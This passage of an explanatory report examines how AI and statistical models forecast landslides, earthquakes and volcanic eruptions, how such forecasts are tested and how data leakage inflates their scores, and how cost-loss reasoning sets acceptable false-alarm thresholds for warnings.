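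Nocentini and colleagues tested the maps on independent data from February and March 2024, when several landslides struck the area. Because that period was so wet, the test provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary periods. The warning system that would use the maps is still a prototype.

### Hong Kong's 90%

Hong Kong has run a landslide warning system since 1977, longer than anywhere else. Its Geotechnical Engineering Office presented a fifth generation in October 2025. According to Wu (2025), in *AI-powered landslip warning system with 90 percent accuracy to launch in 2026*, the office trained it on more than 380 rainfall events from 1996 to 2023, 2,700 landslide reports and data on about 60,000 man-made slopes. The new system forecast reported landslides with over 90% accuracy, compared with close to 70% for the existing one.

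RTHK's *Vigilance call as govt hones storm-coping techniques* (2026) reports that the system estimates the number of landslide reports in real time. The 90% accuracy figure might describe how close that estimate comes to the real number, or the share of landslides that the system forecast. On the second measure, a system that warned in every storm would score 100%. Only the false alarm ratio would show whether the system warns too often, and officials have not given one with the 90% figure.

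The training data, as Wu describes them, couldn't be used to calculate the false alarm ratio either, because all 380 events had documented landslides and measuring false alarms requires storms that caused none. The test was also retrospective. The office tried the system during the 2025 rainy season. Edward Chu, a senior engineer, said he was satisfied but gave no hit rate or false alarm ratio.

Which landslides the data include also matters. Hong Kong has recorded an average of about 300 a year over the past three decades, which would make roughly 8,400 in the 28 years the data cover. The 2,700 reports are about a third of that. Descriptions of the system mention man-made slopes, but 24% of landslides between 2015 and 2024 were on natural hillsides, as were most of the nine serious ones the Ombudsman reviewed. A model that does well on registered slopes could still do poorly where the most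 dangerous landslides start.

The public warning covers the whole territory, so it counts as a false alarm if only a few landslides follow. The Civil Engineering and Development Department (2025), the office's parent department, accepts that false alarms are inevitable and that sudden rain can cause landslides before a warning goes out. Raymond Cheung, the head of the office, has said that more than 90% of fatal landslides happened while a warning was in force. If the older system already covered most of the deadly storms, the new one could help mainly by reducing false alarms or by showing where landslides are likely. The 90% accuracy figure doesn't measure either of these.

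The system seems to have entered service in 2026. In May, The Standard reported that the department had "fully implemented" it, while TVB News' *New tech to prevent landslides in Hong Kong* reported that the department would introduce it during the year. By July, Cheung was describing the AI as already introduced, according to Wen Wei Po's *李家超視察土力工程處 部署高科技方案應對颱風季* (2026), and again put its accuracy at 90%. In September, the government listed the system among the first it would connect to its planned emergency management platform, the "AI City Brain". *AI城市大腦首階段料2028年完成* (2026), from Hong Kong's Information Services Department, gives early 2028 as the target for the platform's first stage. The 2026 rainy season should therefore have produced the first full set of operational alarms, from which the office could calculate the missing ratio.

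### Forecasting when one slope will fail

Many slopes creep for years and then speed up before they collapse. The simplest alarm sounds when the speed passes a set value. A more ambitious method forecasts the time of collapse. Close to failure, a slope's acceleration often grows with the square of its speed *v*:

d*v* ÷ d*t* = *Av*²

Solving this gives

1 ÷ *v* = *A*(*t*ₓ − *t*)

where *t*ₓ is the time of failure and *A* is a constant for the slope. The inverse of the speed therefore falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the moment of collapse. If a slope moves 10 mm a day on Monday and 20 mm a day on Friday, four days later, the inverse has halved from 0.1 to 0.05, and the line reaches zero on the following Tuesday.

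*A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning* (Lei and Sornette, 2026) gives one good and one bad example of landslide warning. At Preonzo in Switzerland, an alarm based on the slope's speed allowed an evacuation before the mountainside fell. At Veslemannen in Norway, the usual methods produced frequent false alarms because the slope repeatedly sped up, which pointed to a date for collapse, and then slowed down again.

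Lei and Sornette propose watching for three signs together: the distribution of daily speeds shifts towards higher values, some speeds become too extreme to belong to that distribution, and a curve fitted to the accelerating movement, allowing for oscillations, gives a range of likely failure dates. They combine the signs into a traffic-light scale on which red means that extreme speeds have appeared across much of the slope. The method uses statistical physics, not machine learning. They replayed the records of Preonzo, Veslemannen and the Stampa rockfall, also in Norway, using only the data available at each moment. All three records lead up to a landslide, so the test can't show how often the scale would turn red on a slope that never fails.

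DiffX-P3, a model developed by Antoinette Tordesillas of the University of Melbourne and colleagues, generates possible future movements of a slope by combining the laws of soil and rock failure with patterns learned from slopes that failed elsewhere, including in open-pit mines. According to Xinhua's *AI framework uses slope physics to forecast landslide risks* (2026), it predicted accelerating movement at four sites outside its training data better than existing methods did. Predicting movement at new sites addresses the hardest problem for a model trained on a single slope, which usually has no earlier collapse to learn from. But the slopes at all four sites did accelerate, and a warning agency would also need to know how the model performs on slopes that keep creeping without accelerating.

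China has the largest monitoring effort. 纵相新闻's *纯探讨：AI能做到预测泥石流吗？* (2026) cites official figures of more than 75,000 automatic stations and nearly 400,000 instruments by the end of 2025, and 401 successfully forecast disasters. Software also compares satellite images to find widening cracks and sends the suspected sites to local staff to check. The official figures don't include the number of alarms, so they don't show how often residents evacuated unnecessarily.

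### Filtering the alarms from crackmeters

Agencies in Fujian, in south-east China, use crackmeters, instruments fixed across a crack to measure how far it opens. An alarm goes off when the opening passes a fixed limit, and most alarms are false. *Reducing False Alarms in Small-Scale Slope Early Warning Systems* (2026) presents a transformer that checks each alarm. It has separate branches for rainfall and crack movement because the two are recorded at different rates. The network uses earlier rain to interpret later movement but not the reverse, because movement can't cause rain.

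In the test, the model recognised 130 of 139 genuine warnings, a hit rate of 93.5%. It suppressed the other nine, which the crackmeters alone would have delivered, so the filter does carry a safety risk. It also let through 13 false alarms, giving a precision of 90.9%.

The precision would also be much lower in daily use. The training data contained 1,082 false alarms and 116 genuine warnings, about nine to one, and the ratio in the field is probably far higher. The paper gives a figure of less than 0.03% over five years, which is more likely the share of alarms that checks confirmed than the false alarm rate. One of its two anonymous referees calls it a false alarm rate, but a rate that low would leave nothing to filter. If it is the share confirmed, at most three in 10,000 alarms were genuine. If the filter let through 1% of false alarms (the rate that 13 would represent if the test set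 had the training set's proportions), about 100 false alarms would remain alongside the three genuine ones. Staff would have 99% fewer alarms to check, but 97% of those left would still be false.

The referees raised more basic objections. One noted that the paper never defines "false alarm", which could mean a faulty reading, a real movement that stopped, a deliberately cautious warning or a movement unrelated to landslides. These need different remedies, and suppressing warnings of real movements that stop could be dangerous. The same referee doubted that a widening crack represents the movement of the whole slope. They asked for a comparison with simpler fixes, such as separate limits for each site, and wondered whether a sophisticated model was compensating for poor monitoring.

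The other referee, who recommended minor revisions, focused on the data. Field checks had confirmed only 93 genuine warnings, and the developers reached 255 by adding readings from around the same times. Those readings are similar, so the model may have learned to recognise particular episodes. The genuine warnings came from only 52 of the 429 sensors, all in one province with similar geology and climate. Some of the scaling may also have used the test data, which would make the results look better than they should. These problems do not show that the filter fails, but the evidence for its hit rate is weaker than 139 cases suggest.

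### Sensors in India, rain gauges in Nepal

Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, an Indian university, buries probes in slopes to measure water pressure, soil moisture, tilt, strain and vibration. *A Multilevel AI-IoT Operational System for Landslide Early Warning* (Ramesh, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probes send their readings over a wireless network and save power by taking frequent readings only when the danger rises. The system in Munnar, Kerala, has issued warnings in 11 of the years from 2005 to 2025, according to its developers. Kerala is also the state where the 2024 Wayanad landslides led to a dispute over who had warned whom. A second system, with 11 probes and more than 200 sensors, has operated in Sikkim, in the Himalayas, since 2018.

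The developers call the system AI-enabled, but they mostly describe its sensors and network and don't identify a machine-learning model behind the warnings. They report successful warnings but not the number of false alarms or missed landslides, so the system's performance can't be compared with that of a simple threshold on water pressure.

In Nepal, where landslides killed more than 300 people in 2024, Tordesillas and her partners began a trial in two districts. Her team expects the system to predict landslides up to weeks ahead from rainfall, ground movement, satellite images and local observations. *Landslide-prone Nepal tests AI-powered warning system* (Ojha, 2025) describes the trial as of August 2025. A primary school teacher in the village of Kimtang photographed her rain gauge every morning and sent the picture to Kathmandu, where an adviser compared the reading with a threshold.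 The AI part was not yet running because it needed one to two years of data and the project had collected only two months' worth. On that schedule it would have enough data between mid-2026 and mid-2027, and until then the trial is a conventional rainfall warning system with a new way of collecting readings.

Rain gauges can't help predict every landslide in high mountains. On 26 August 2026, a flow of mud and rock that started on the Nepali side of the border struck the crossing at Gyirong, in Tibet. Experts at a Chinese mountain-hazards institute suspected that the cause was a collapse of ice and rock at high altitude rather than a single rainstorm. A model trained on rainfall and the movement of slopes near villages would have little information for predicting such a flow.

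### How many systems are running

Salam and colleagues searched papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found 61 warning systems for rainfall-induced landslides in 23 countries. Only 14, in ten countries, were operational, and most of those covered only part of the area at risk.

| Systems in the review | Found | Operational |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61 | 14 |
| With a rainfall threshold | 26 | 13 |
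| With AI in at least one step | 17 | 1 |
| For a single slope or site | 19 | 1 |
| With buried sensors for water pressure or ground movement | 15 | 2 |

In a review by Salam and colleagues, half the systems that used a threshold were in operation, compared with one of the 17 that used AI, which was in Sitka, Alaska. The review attributes the difference partly to a lack of training data and partly to distrust of predictions that come without an explanation. Age probably contributes too, since agencies have used thresholds for decades and many of the machine learning models in the review were only a few years old.

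The figures are approximate because several papers describe different methods for the same place and the search covered only work in English. Salam and colleagues separately list 30 older systems, including those in Japan and Hong Kong. Of these, 18 were operational, and all 18 used thresholds. But a neural network sets the threshold in Japan, so a count of systems that use AI can miss a learned model that has been in national use for twenty years.

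The review counts only one single-slope system as operational, in south-west China. The number is low largely because of cost. Buried instruments are expensive to maintain and measure only the points where they sit, so protecting even a small community takes many of them. A better model reduces that expense only if it can work with fewer instruments.

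## How can a forecast be tested when the event may not come for decades?

Researchers can't wait for enough disasters at a single fault or volcano to test a model there. Instead, they test it on smaller events, pool data from many places, or withhold past events from the model and check whether it would have forecast them. All of these methods can mislead, especially about the rare, violent events that people most want warning of.

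### Gaps in the record

Evaluators score forecasts against ground truth, the record of what happened, and the gaps in that record differ between hazards. Earthquake catalogues are the fullest. A network records large earthquakes within minutes and small ones by the thousand, but it misses many below a certain size, which seismologists call the magnitude of completeness. That limit rises after a large earthquake, because the waves from bigger shocks hide those from smaller ones. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, a benchmark for forecasting models, simulate the loss with the formula

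*M*c = *M* ÷ 2 − 0.25 − log₁₀ *t*

where *M* is the magnitude of the large earthquake and *t* the number of days since it struck. One hour after a magnitude 7 earthquake, the catalogue is complete only above about magnitude 4.6. After a day the limit is 3.25, and after ten days 2.25. The record is therefore poorest in the first hours, when people most need an aftershock forecast.

Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in the Earth. A USGS dataset that many machine-learning researchers used for Japan included smaller earthquakes before 2009, but from then on contained only those above magnitude 4. A model trained on it could learn that earthquakes in Japan had suddenly become less frequent.

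An observatory rarely misses an eruption at a volcano it is monitoring, but someone has to decide what counts as an eruption. The Whakaari model's developers counted only sudden explosions with hazardous effects such as ashfall. Like New Zealand's monitoring scientists, they excluded a short series of steam bursts in December 2020. Those bursts came during the model's live trial, so a broader definition would have provided an eruption to test the forecasts against.

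Landslides have the least complete record, since many happen where nobody sees or reports them. An apparent false alarm may therefore be a hit. Suppose an agency issues 100 warnings, landslides follow 40 of them, and people report the landslides in only half of those 40 cases. The evaluator finds 20 hits and a false alarm ratio of 80%, when the true figure is 60%. If *c* is the share of correct warnings for which someone reports a landslide, then

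measured share of correct warnings = *c* × true share

The hit rate can also be wrong, because a warning may send inspectors out to look for landslides, and the record then includes a larger share of the landslides the model caught than of those it missed. Missing reports also affect training, because a slope that failed unnoticed is labelled as safe.

### How many eruptions a test needs

The Whakaari model caught six of seven past eruptions, a hit rate of 86%. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. Its lower end is the hit rate *p* at which a model would catch six or more of seven eruptions only 2.5% of the time:

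7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷ = 0.025

The lower end of the 95% interval is 42%. The upper end is 99.6%, the detection rate at which a model would catch six or fewer of the seven eruptions only 2.5% of the time. The record is therefore consistent with a model that misses more than half of all eruptions and with one that misses almost none. If the count is by eruptive period, the model caught four of five, and the interval is 28% to 99.5%.

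Evaluators can also work out in advance how many eruptions they need. Suppose they want to tell a model with an 86% hit rate (*p*₁) from one with 60% (*p*₀). By the normal approximation, the number is

*n* = [(1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Using 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The calculation gives a sample of 24 eruptions, and the time needed to record that many depends on the volcano.

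| Volcano | Rate | Years until 24 events |
|---|---|---|
| Piton de la Fournaise | About two eruptions a year | 12 |
| Whakaari, every eruption | Seven in nine years | 31 |
| Whakaari, eruptive periods | Five in nine years | 43 |
| A volcano that erupts every 20 years | One in 20 years | 480 |

Testing a forecasting method on many volcanoes at once shortens the wait. Twenty-four volcanoes that each erupt every 20 years would together produce 24 eruptions in about 20 years. But the test would give an average hit rate for all of them, and an observatory needs to know the rate at its own volcano.

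False alarms happen more often than eruptions, so evaluators can estimate their rate sooner, though not precisely. The three false alarms in the 18-month trial at Whakaari are consistent with a long-run rate of 0.4 to 5.8 a year.

Long-term earthquake forecasts are even harder to check. The forecast chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles region within 30 years is 60%. That period will provide only one outcome, and neither result would be surprising. By the same formula, telling a true chance of 60% from one of 30% takes 21 independent 30-year periods, or 630 years in one region.

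### Testing on the past and on the future

In a pseudo-prospective test, the strictest kind of retrospective test, developers fit the model only to earlier data and then test it on later data as if the events in it had not yet happened. EFEHR's *European Forecast Testing Center* defines a prospective test as one that uses data recorded after the forecasts have been issued.

Pseudo-prospective tests are popular because they take days instead of decades. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) recommends them as preparation for prospective tests, or as a complement to them, where live forecasting isn't yet feasible. The weakness of pseudo-prospective tests is that the developers still know what happened. They can, even unconsciously, choose a region, minimum magnitude and type of model that suit the events withheld from the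 software.

Prospective testing requires a model to stay unchanged, which is a drawback because agencies want to correct faults as they find them. Some volcanologists argue that any change to a machine-learning model restarts its prospective test. By that standard, the improved Whakaari model began with no prospective record, because its developers had added an earthquake filter after the trial. Running the old version alongside the new one would preserve the old record, but the new version would still have to build up its own.

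### How answers leak into training

Leakage happens when information from the test data gets into a model's training, so the model scores better in the test than it would in use. As of May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 41 papers that had found leakage, affecting 648 studies across 30 fields.

Aftershocks make earthquake data especially prone to leakage. One widely used dataset for Japan alternated month-long segments between training and testing. If a large earthquake strikes in a test month and the next month is in the training set, the model trains on that earthquake's aftershocks and learns roughly where and when it struck. The dataset also left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which removed the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake and its aftershocks.

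Stockman and colleagues rebuilt the dataset in chronological order, restored the missing months, and scored three neural models on both versions. They used a measure called information gain. For each earthquake, they took the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave it and subtracted the logarithm of the probability from a constant rate, then averaged the differences. A gain of 2 means the model gave the earthquakes that happened about seven times as much probability, on average, as the constant rate did.

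| Model | Gain on the original dataset | Gain on the corrected dataset | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSTPP | 12.2 | 2.8 | 77% |
| DeepSTPP | 11.8 | 3.0 | 75% |
| NSTPP | 11.3 | 2.0 | 82% |

A gain of 11 corresponds to a factor of about 60,000, which should have looked suspicious in a field where forecasts improve slowly. The split and the missing earthquakes together account for most of the apparent skill, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

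Leakage can also come from software. QuakeGPT is a transformer that extends an index of earthquake potential, calculated from monthly counts of small earthquakes. In *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan*, Nanjo, Yazbeck and colleagues (2026) found that its published code let the model use the true values for a month and later months when calculating that month's value. They also found that the code chose which version of the model to keep by its score on the test data.

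They corrected both. They simulated 1,000 years of earthquakes, trained the model on years 11 to 800, used years 801 to 900 to choose which version to keep, and tested it on the last 100. On real data, the corrected model matched the index closely a month ahead, except when a new burst of earthquakes began, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

The index still contains some hindsight. Nanjo and colleagues averaged 101 versions of it, giving more weight to those that had best anticipated the region's large earthquakes, then evaluated the average on the same earthquakes. The evaluation covers 153 months of about four weeks each, but each month's score depends on whether a large earthquake followed within a year. The one-year windows of neighbouring months overlap almost entirely, so the test contains fewer than 12 independent years.

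### Forecasts fixed in advance

Seismologists set up the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) to prevent these problems. Its testing centres run models on agreed data and score them with fixed statistical tests, so modellers can't later choose a measure that favours their own models. By 2018 it had four centres and more than 400 models and model versions under evaluation, according to *Preface to the Focus Section* (2018).

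Stockman and colleagues describe a procedure for testing daily forecasts in which a model simulates the next 24 hours 10,000 times and an evaluator compares the real day with the simulations. If 40 earthquakes occurred and only 50 of the 10,000 simulations had that many, the model fails that day's test for the number of earthquakes. Similar tests cover location and magnitude. The tests use a 5% significance level, so even a perfect model would pass on only about 95% of days.

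The longest experiment covers California. According to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, 27 models ran automatically from August 2007 to August 2018, and some were consistent with the earthquakes that followed. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) published the forecasts in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*. Developers can now compare a new model with forecasts made before the earthquakes, though the new model will still have the benefit of hindsight.

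*A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of 1-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* reports that the experiment included nearly 600 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. That is far more than the seven eruptions at Whakaari. But if earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, only about 60 of the 600 would be above magnitude 4.95, six above 5.95 and fewer than one above 6.95. The test did include one of magnitude 7.2, which struck Baja California, Mexico, in 2010. Even ten years of careful testing mostly measures how well models forecast earthquakes that do little damage, and applying the result to large ones assumes that they follow the same rules.

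### The aftershock network of 2018

A weak comparison can mislead as badly as leaked data. *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, 2018) presented a neural network that forecast where aftershocks would occur. For each cell in a grid around a large earthquake, the network took 12 numbers describing the estimated change in stress, passed them through six layers of 50 nodes and gave a score for whether the cell would contain an aftershock.

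The network had 13,451 parameters and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.85. Coulomb stress, the standard physical measure, scored 0.58, hardly better than guessing. The headline of a news story in *Nature* was "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

In June 2019 Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at DataRobot, published a critique of the network. In notes titled *aftershocks issues*, Shah reported that the network scored higher on the test data than on its training data, which is unusual and can be a sign of leakage. Shah also got similar results using 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million. According to Synced (2019), the network's developers responded sharply and questioned Shah's knowledge of earthquakes.

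The decisive objection concerned the baseline. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with a logistic regression, which has the form

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁ log₁₀ *x*)))

where *x* is the sum of the absolute stress changes in a cell. It has two parameters, and its AUC was also 0.85. The four members of the 2018 team had themselves reported that figure for simple stress measures in 2017. Both models also had a precision of 5.4% at a threshold of 0.5, so about 95% of the cells they marked had no aftershock.

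Mignan and Broccardo then dropped stress, which researchers have to estimate, and used two quantities closer to measurement: the distance from the fault rupture and how far the fault had slipped on average. With three parameters, this version reached 0.86. Its fitted numbers reduce to a simple rule. The score is above one half wherever

distance < 24 km × √(average slip in metres)

If the fault slipped four metres, the model marks every cell within about 49 km, a map that a person could draw with a ruler. The network had learned that aftershocks cluster near the fault, which seismologists already knew.

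### Neural models against the standard one

Agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland forecast aftershocks with the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model (ETAS), a statistical model from the 1980s. It treats every earthquake as a possible trigger of others. In its simplest form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time *t* is

rate(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *k*(*mⱼ*) *g*(*t* − *tⱼ*)

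where *μ* is a constant background rate. Each past earthquake *j*, which had magnitude *mⱼ* and struck at time *tⱼ*, adds a contribution. The factor *k* grows exponentially with magnitude, and *g* fades as time passes.

Stockman and colleagues compared ETAS with five neural models on several California catalogues, keeping the data in chronological order. Some of the neural models matched or slightly beat ETAS on timing, but ETAS was always better at location, and none of the five outperformed it overall. In the daily CSEP tests on the statewide catalogue, the number of earthquakes fell within ETAS's forecast range on 95.8% of days. Only two of the neural models ran fast enough for that test, and they passed on about 86% of days. On a dense catalogue from the San Jacinto fault, one of the two passed on 0.5% of days.

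The neural models did relatively well in quiet periods and in swarms, which are not set off by a single large earthquake, and worst after large earthquakes. Stockman and colleagues point to two reasons. None of the five models takes magnitude into account the way ETAS does, so a magnitude 7 earthquake affects their forecasts little more than a magnitude 3. Some also base their forecasts on only the last 20 earthquakes, which may span just a few minutes after a large shock.

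*Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Fusion, a neural model that takes the ETAS estimate as an extra input. In a test on the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy, Fusion forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above better than ETAS did, provided its input included much smaller earthquakes, down to about magnitude 1.2. The advantage was modest but spread over many earthquakes, with Fusion giving 55–58% of them a higher probability than ETAS did. Fusion was no better than ETAS at forecasting magnitude. Someone deciding whether to re-enter a damaged building has limited use for a slightly better estimate of when the next aftershock will come if nothing indicates whether it will be dangerous.

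QuakeGen, a diffusion model (the kind of neural network behind many image generators), has done better on location. It uses the earthquakes of the previous 32 days and the first 1.6 hours after the main shock to generate maps of the aftershocks to come (Zhu, 2026, *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*). Zhu tested it on 80 sequences from 2024 and 2025 against the statistical model behind the US Geological Survey's public aftershock forecasts. For the first three hours, QuakeGen assigned roughly four times as much probability to the places where aftershocks occurred, and over 30 days about twice as much. The older model spreads its forecast in a broad circle, while QuakeGen follows the line of the fault. In southern California, QuakeGen performed similarly to ETAS models tuned to each area.

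Zhu calls the test on the 80 sequences "strictly prospective", but the earthquakes had already happened when Zhu built the model, so by the usual definition it was pseudo-prospective. Zhu also kept only sequences with at least 100 recorded aftershocks, and a forecaster can't know 1.6 hours after the main shock whether a sequence will reach that number. QuakeGen trained on sequences chosen in the same way, so it had learned to expect many aftershocks. The older model's settings describe ordinary sequences, which may partly explain why it forecast only 63% of the observed number over 30 days in the typical case. The older model's location errors don't depend on how Zhu chose the sequences in the same way, so they are the stronger evidence for QuakeGen.

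QuakeGen also undercounted the aftershocks of the largest earthquake in the test, the magnitude 8.8 off Kamchatka in 2025, and missed part of the rupture's length. Zhu attributes this to the small number of great earthquakes in the training data and proposes adding simulated ones.

### Records that models make

Machine learning now also produces much of the record that seismologists use to test other models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets* ran two neural pickers over 8.6 million examples in eight datasets and looked for disagreements with the labels. Unlabelled earthquakes were the most common error. Other examples were labelled as noise but contained earthquakes, had wave arrivals marked seconds too early or late, or had labels for earthquakes that weren't there.

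Error rates ranged from almost zero to 8% across the datasets, and averaged 3.9% when each dataset counted equally. About 5.5% of all the earthquake examples contained an unlabelled earthquake, which is higher than the average because the largest datasets were among the worst. The true rate is probably higher still, since the researchers counted such an error only when both pickers found it, and both had trained on imperfect labels. A test on such data counts a false alarm when a picker finds a real but unlabelled earthquake. If two pickers' scores differ by only a percentage point or two, label errors may determine which one scores higher.

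Catalogues built with neural pickers are far larger than conventional ones. For central Italy in 2016 and 2017, the conventional catalogue lists 82,356 earthquakes and the one built with a neural picker lists 900,050. *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* (2026) compared the two using the same stations. With the neural picker, the magnitude of completeness fell throughout the region, typically from 1.6 to 0.5.

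However, the neural picker's performance varied more from station to station than that of conventional methods, perhaps because of local noise or ground conditions unlike those in its training data. The improvement was largest where stations were dense and smaller near the edge of the network. A forecasting model trained on this catalogue could therefore treat good detection as high seismic activity.

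Xiong and colleagues used this learned catalogue for their test in central Italy. They left out the earthquakes' locations, so uneven coverage across the map matters less. But detection also dropped for a time after each large shock, and Fusion may have learned those drops along with the real pattern of aftershocks. Removing the smallest earthquakes would make the record more uniform, but it would also remove most of Fusion's advantage. When the input contained only earthquakes above about magnitude 2.3, ETAS often did as well or better.

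## How many false alarms are too many?

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much loss each one causes and how much harm a correct warning prevents. People can be right to act on warnings even when nine in ten are false, if acting takes little time and money and the danger is deadly, but they may do better to ignore warnings that are right half the time if acting takes a lot of either. These comparisons leave out the possibility that people stop responding after false alarms, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

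### The cost-loss rule

Suppose acting on a warning costs *C*, whether or not the event follows. If nobody acts and the event comes, the loss is *L*.

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | *C* | *C* |
| **Do nothing** | *L* | 0 |

If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while acting always costs *C*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *C* < *pL*, or

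*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Meteorologists have used this rule since at least the 1950s. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies it to Aesop's fable. Answering the shepherd boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour. Three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his cries could be false.

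Acting rarely prevents the whole loss, so *L* should include only the part that acting prevents. The rule minimises the average cost over many warnings, so a small company that couldn't survive one large loss has reason to act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

The costs in the next table are invented. The printer, whose presses jam in strong shaking, is a fictional example from Minson and colleagues.

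| User | Action | Cost of acting | Loss avoided | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | Shut down the presses | $200 | $1,000 | 20% |
| School | Pupils get under their desks | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Train operator | Stop the trains for 20 minutes | $100,000 | $100 million | 0.1% |
| Tour company | Cancel a day's trip to a volcano | $14,000 | $110 million | 0.013% |

Stopping trains costs 500 times as much as sending pupils under their desks, but the train operator should act at a lower probability than the school because a derailment at full speed can kill hundreds of people. The tour company's threshold is the lowest because its customers have almost no protection once an eruption starts. Its cost is based on 47 people whose visits are worth $300 each, and its loss is based on 22 deaths valued at $5 million each, similar to the values governments use when they weigh safety measures.

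A public warning has a single threshold for everyone who receives it. If an agency published the probability instead, each user could apply their own threshold, though phone users couldn't do that in the few seconds before an earthquake's shaking arrives.

### A visit to Whakaari

While the improved Whakaari model has a warning in force, the chance of an eruption is about 8.1% in 48 hours. Assume that a tour group spends an hour and a half on the island and that the eruption is equally likely at any moment in the 48 hours. The chance that it comes during the visit is

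8.1% × 1.5 ÷ 48 = 0.25%

If every eruption were as deadly as the one in 2019, which killed 22 of the 47 people on the island, a visitor's risk of death would be 0.25% × 22 ÷ 47, or about 1 in 850. More than 90% of the 48-hour periods under warning would still pass without an eruption.

The same calculation gives the risk for the other estimates of the chance of an eruption.

| Estimate | Eruption within 48 hours | Eruption during a visit | Risk of death per visit |
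|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no warning in force | 0.064% | 0.002% | 1 in 107,000 |
| Average, 2011 to November 2019 | 0.37% | 0.012% | 1 in 18,500 |
| Expert panel, 2 December 2019 | 0.6–1.1% | 0.02–0.03% | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 6,200 |
| Model, warning in force | 8.1% | 0.25% | 1 in 850 |

With a threshold of 0.013%, the tour company should run trips when no warning is in force and cancel them when one is. It should also have cancelled on the expert panel's estimate, but that conclusion is less secure because if a visit were worth $600 instead of $300, the threshold would double to about 0.026%, in the middle of the panel's range. A warning from the model raises the risk to about 20 times the 0.013% threshold, so moderate changes to the invented costs don't affect the decision to cancel when the model warns.

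Cancelling one trip on each of the 14 or so days a year under warning would cost about $200,000 and prevent about 0.8 deaths, on average.

The 8.1% is based on only five eruptions, and the true figure could plausibly be between 3% and 18%. That range puts the risk per visit between about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 400. The calculation may also overstate the deaths, because some of the earlier eruptions were smaller than the one in 2019. But it leaves out the survivors' injuries, many of them severe.

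For comparison, by 2018 GNS Science had rules limiting the risk its own staff could take at volcanoes. Above a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the head of volcanology had to approve the trip. Above 1 in 10,000, a divisional director had to approve it too, and above 1 in 1,000 nobody could go. A risk of 1 in 850 in an hour and a half is about 1 in 1,300 per hour, just below the level at which trips were banned. GNS Science used these calculations only for its staff, so tourists could sometimes visit places that were closed to its scientists.

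Guides face the risk repeatedly. A common upper limit for the risk of death at work is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a single visit while a warning is in force would carry more than ten times that risk.

A tour company that decides for itself may use a much higher threshold than the public would want. Suppose it expected to pay only $5 million of the $110 million loss, with victims, families and insurers bearing the rest. Its threshold would be $14,000 ÷ $5 million, or 0.28%, so it would run the trip at a risk of 0.25%. According to Eos, survivors and victims' families criticised companies for running tours while the volcano was more active than usual. When the University of Auckland announced the model, Professor Cronin, one of its developers, asked whether policymakers, landowners, Māori tribes and tour operators wanted a system whose alerts "would need to be enforced".

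### The best threshold for earthquake alerts

Minson and colleagues found that an obvious rule for earthquake alerts, sending one when the expected shaking is strong enough to cause damage, performs poorly. They simulated 480,000 years of Californian earthquakes and ten million earthquakes at random places in the state. For each one, they compared the shaking that a perfectly informed system would predict with shaking that varied around that prediction, typically by a factor of two.

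Only a tiny share of small earthquakes shake a place much harder than expected, but small earthquakes are so common that these exceptions cause most of the damaging shaking at any one site. A system that sends warnings only when the predicted shaking is damaging misses them.

To find the best threshold, the study calculated how much of the preventable loss an alert system saves, after subtracting the cost of acting:

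share saved = (1 − (*f* + 1) ÷ *r*) ÷ (*m* + 1)

Here *r* is the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting, *f* is the number of false alerts for each correct one, and *m* is the number of missed earthquakes for each correct alert. The table applies the formula to users who suffer damage when the ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity. One column is for a user with *r* = 100, and the other is for the printer, with *r* = 5.

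| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that are false | Share saved, *r* = 100 | Share saved, *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

The system that is wrong about four times in five saves the first user the most. Under the cost-loss rule, that user's best threshold is even lower, at 1%. The printer does better at 10% than at 50%, but at 5% the cost of unnecessary shutdowns cancels nearly all the benefit. Even a perfect system could save the printer only 80%, because each press shutdown costs $200.

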